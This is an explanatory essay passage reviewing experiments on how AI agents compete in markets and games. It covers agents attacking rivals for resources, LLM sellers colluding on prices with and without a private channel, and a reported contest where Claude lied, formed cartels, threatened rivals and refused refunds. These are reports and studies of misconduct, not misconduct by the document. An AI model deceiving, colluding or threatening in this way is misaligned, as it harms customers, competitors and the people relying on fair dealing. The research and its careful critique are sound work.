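With 20 apples a minute, there are enough for both agents, so aiming wastes time. Attacking brings a large gain at 10 apples a minute, but that gain would disappear if the rival came back after six seconds. In the actual experiment, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

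Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so a small network may never master it. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, apparently because it helped them dodge.

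Agents in simulated stock markets likewise learned spoofing because of what it led to, without being rewarded for the harmful act itself. But the apple game leaves out much of what restrains a market agent. Firing the beam carried no penalty, and with only two players, the attacker kept the whole benefit.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tried a harsher version with language models. Two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. The instructions set no goal but listed the available actions, including sharing energy and attacking. A successful attack killed the other agent and gave its energy to the attacker.

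| Model | Attacked | Attacked when the instructions called it a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, both Claude models and two smaller GPT models | 0% | 0% |

All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each probably comes from six trials, and 83.3% means five attacks. That is enough to suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved differently, but not to estimate either rate with confidence. These models are also old now. The most useful finding is that one change of wording took GPT-4o from five attacks to one while the energy at stake stayed the same, which a payoff calculation would not have predicted.

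These trials also don't isolate the effect of scarcity. GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally in a simulation with food, but that simulation was also larger, with up to 60 agents, and let them reproduce. Leibo and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so their results are better evidence on scarcity.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents competed for a prize closer to those in real markets, a limited supply of cheap GPU hours. They could pay a fee to guarantee priority, and the researchers varied the fee to see how it affected behaviour. Without being told to, some agents repeatedly captured the cheap hours, and pairs of agents sometimes helped each other get ahead while others waited. The agents they displaced had to use slower or more expensive service, and some jobs went unfinished.

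Paying for priority was within the rules, so most of this was closer to outbidding than to sabotage. A pair that takes turns at the front is more like a small cartel, though it harms competitors rather than customers. Huang and colleagues add that telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough when the environment still rewarded unfair behavior.

### Matching prices without a private channel

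Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, and customers lost out in both versions.

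The second result is weaker evidence than the first. Identical sellers competing fiercely would also charge identical prices, though much closer to the wholesale price. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but does not report what they were. The sellers were also copies of one model, so they may have reached the same price by reasoning in the same way, without responding to each other. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, language-model sellers that couldn't exchange messages stayed below the competitive price on average.

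Whether an agent cooperates can depend on how far ahead it is instructed to look. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a proportional share. In the two-agent version, the whole capacity was worth 2 to either agent. When instructed to consider only the current round, agents settled on the competitive outcome, in which each bids 0.5 for half the capacity, worth 1, and makes 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but makes 0.9, and the network's income falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

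Agents moved towards low bids when their instructions covered ten rounds and explained that everyone would gain by bidding less. Those instructions also recommended punishing anyone who took advantage, so the researchers had largely supplied the scheme themselves. In larger groups where agents could see only the total of all bids, cooperation fell short. As with the petrol stations, cooperation seems to have depended on being able to watch particular rivals.

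### Changing the rules with a technology nobody uses

A company can also hurt a rival by getting the rules changed. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows how this could happen, using more than 580,000 decisions that 13 language models made in bargaining, trading and persuasion games. In its main example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them over how to divide a sum of money. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the agents may exchange messages, to make the division as fair as possible.

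Alice and Bob can first choose from four models, and the regulator picks rules under which Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model that both may use. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would switch to the new model, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator can instead change to rules that score 0.990. Under those rules neither side uses the new model, but Alice gets 0.52, which is 0.03 more than before, and Bob gets only 0.46.

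Bob is Alice's counterparty in this example, since they are dividing a sum. The same manoeuvre could also work against a competitor wherever a regulator's rules affect how much business each firm gets. It resembles the mandatory product standards that Salop and Scheffman described, except that Alice doesn't have to ask for the new rules.

The researchers repeated the calculation in more than 50,000 simulated cases. In many of them, adding a model helped one side and hurt the other, and in about a third of those, neither side used the added model. These results measure how often the opportunity exists, but not how often anyone would take it, because the researchers added every model themselves. A real Alice would have to predict how the regulator would respond, and her gain was small even when she predicted it exactly.

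Shapira and colleagues recommend rules that adapt to new technology, because leaving the rules alone made the outcome worse by the regulator's own measure in roughly 40% of cases. But Alice's trick works only because the regulator adapts. If the regulator could forbid the fifth model and keep the original rules, she would have nothing to gain, though the regulator would also have to forgo models that would have improved the outcome.

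### Training, penalties and reputation

Habits from training can affect a language-model agent's behaviour in a market as much as the market's incentives do. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in the vending contest Vending-Bench Arena, Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic added training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, but a company that trains its own agent to make as much money as possible could bring it back.

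Penalties may also have less effect on these agents than the payoff test assumes. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing content to post on online forums, and they lost points when a post was taken down. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. The two agents that chose harmful content most often, 91.7% and 87.5% of the time, finished last and second to last. Yet agents kept choosing it at high rates whether or not they had just been penalised. The content harmed readers rather than the other agents, so this wasn't interference, but it suggests that a language-model agent might keep sabotaging rivals after sabotage stops being profitable. It might also miss a profitable opportunity that a reinforcement-learning agent would find.

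A neutral judge may restrain agents better than fines do. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), agents under extreme competitive pressure became hostile to each other, especially on questions with no objectively right answer, and feedback from a neutral judge significantly reduced the hostility. Anthropic's server agents had no judge, and they had no reputation to protect because they would never meet again after the four hours. Trading firms and ticket brokers deal with the same exchanges and sellers for years, which should restrain their agents unless the agents can open new accounts, as traders did on Polymarket.

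Using copies of one model probably distorted Anthropic's results too, though in different directions. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a project. Agents this similar may find it easier to agree on a truce, but they are also more likely to flood a queue at the same moment. In a repeated game where they could have gained by cooperating, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other simultaneously. Agents from different companies should vary more, although Anthropic expects them to behave more alike than people would.

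Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a realistic test needs agents with their own objectives, shared rules with consequences, real autonomy and a large population, and that existing systems have only some of these. Anthropic's server test had separate objectives and plenty of autonomy, but only three agents and no rules for settling a dispute. None of the experiments described here varied both the prize and the chance of a fine while letting language-model agents sabotage a competitor. Until someone does that, the payoff test is a better guide to what a market rewards than to what a particular language-model agent will do in it.
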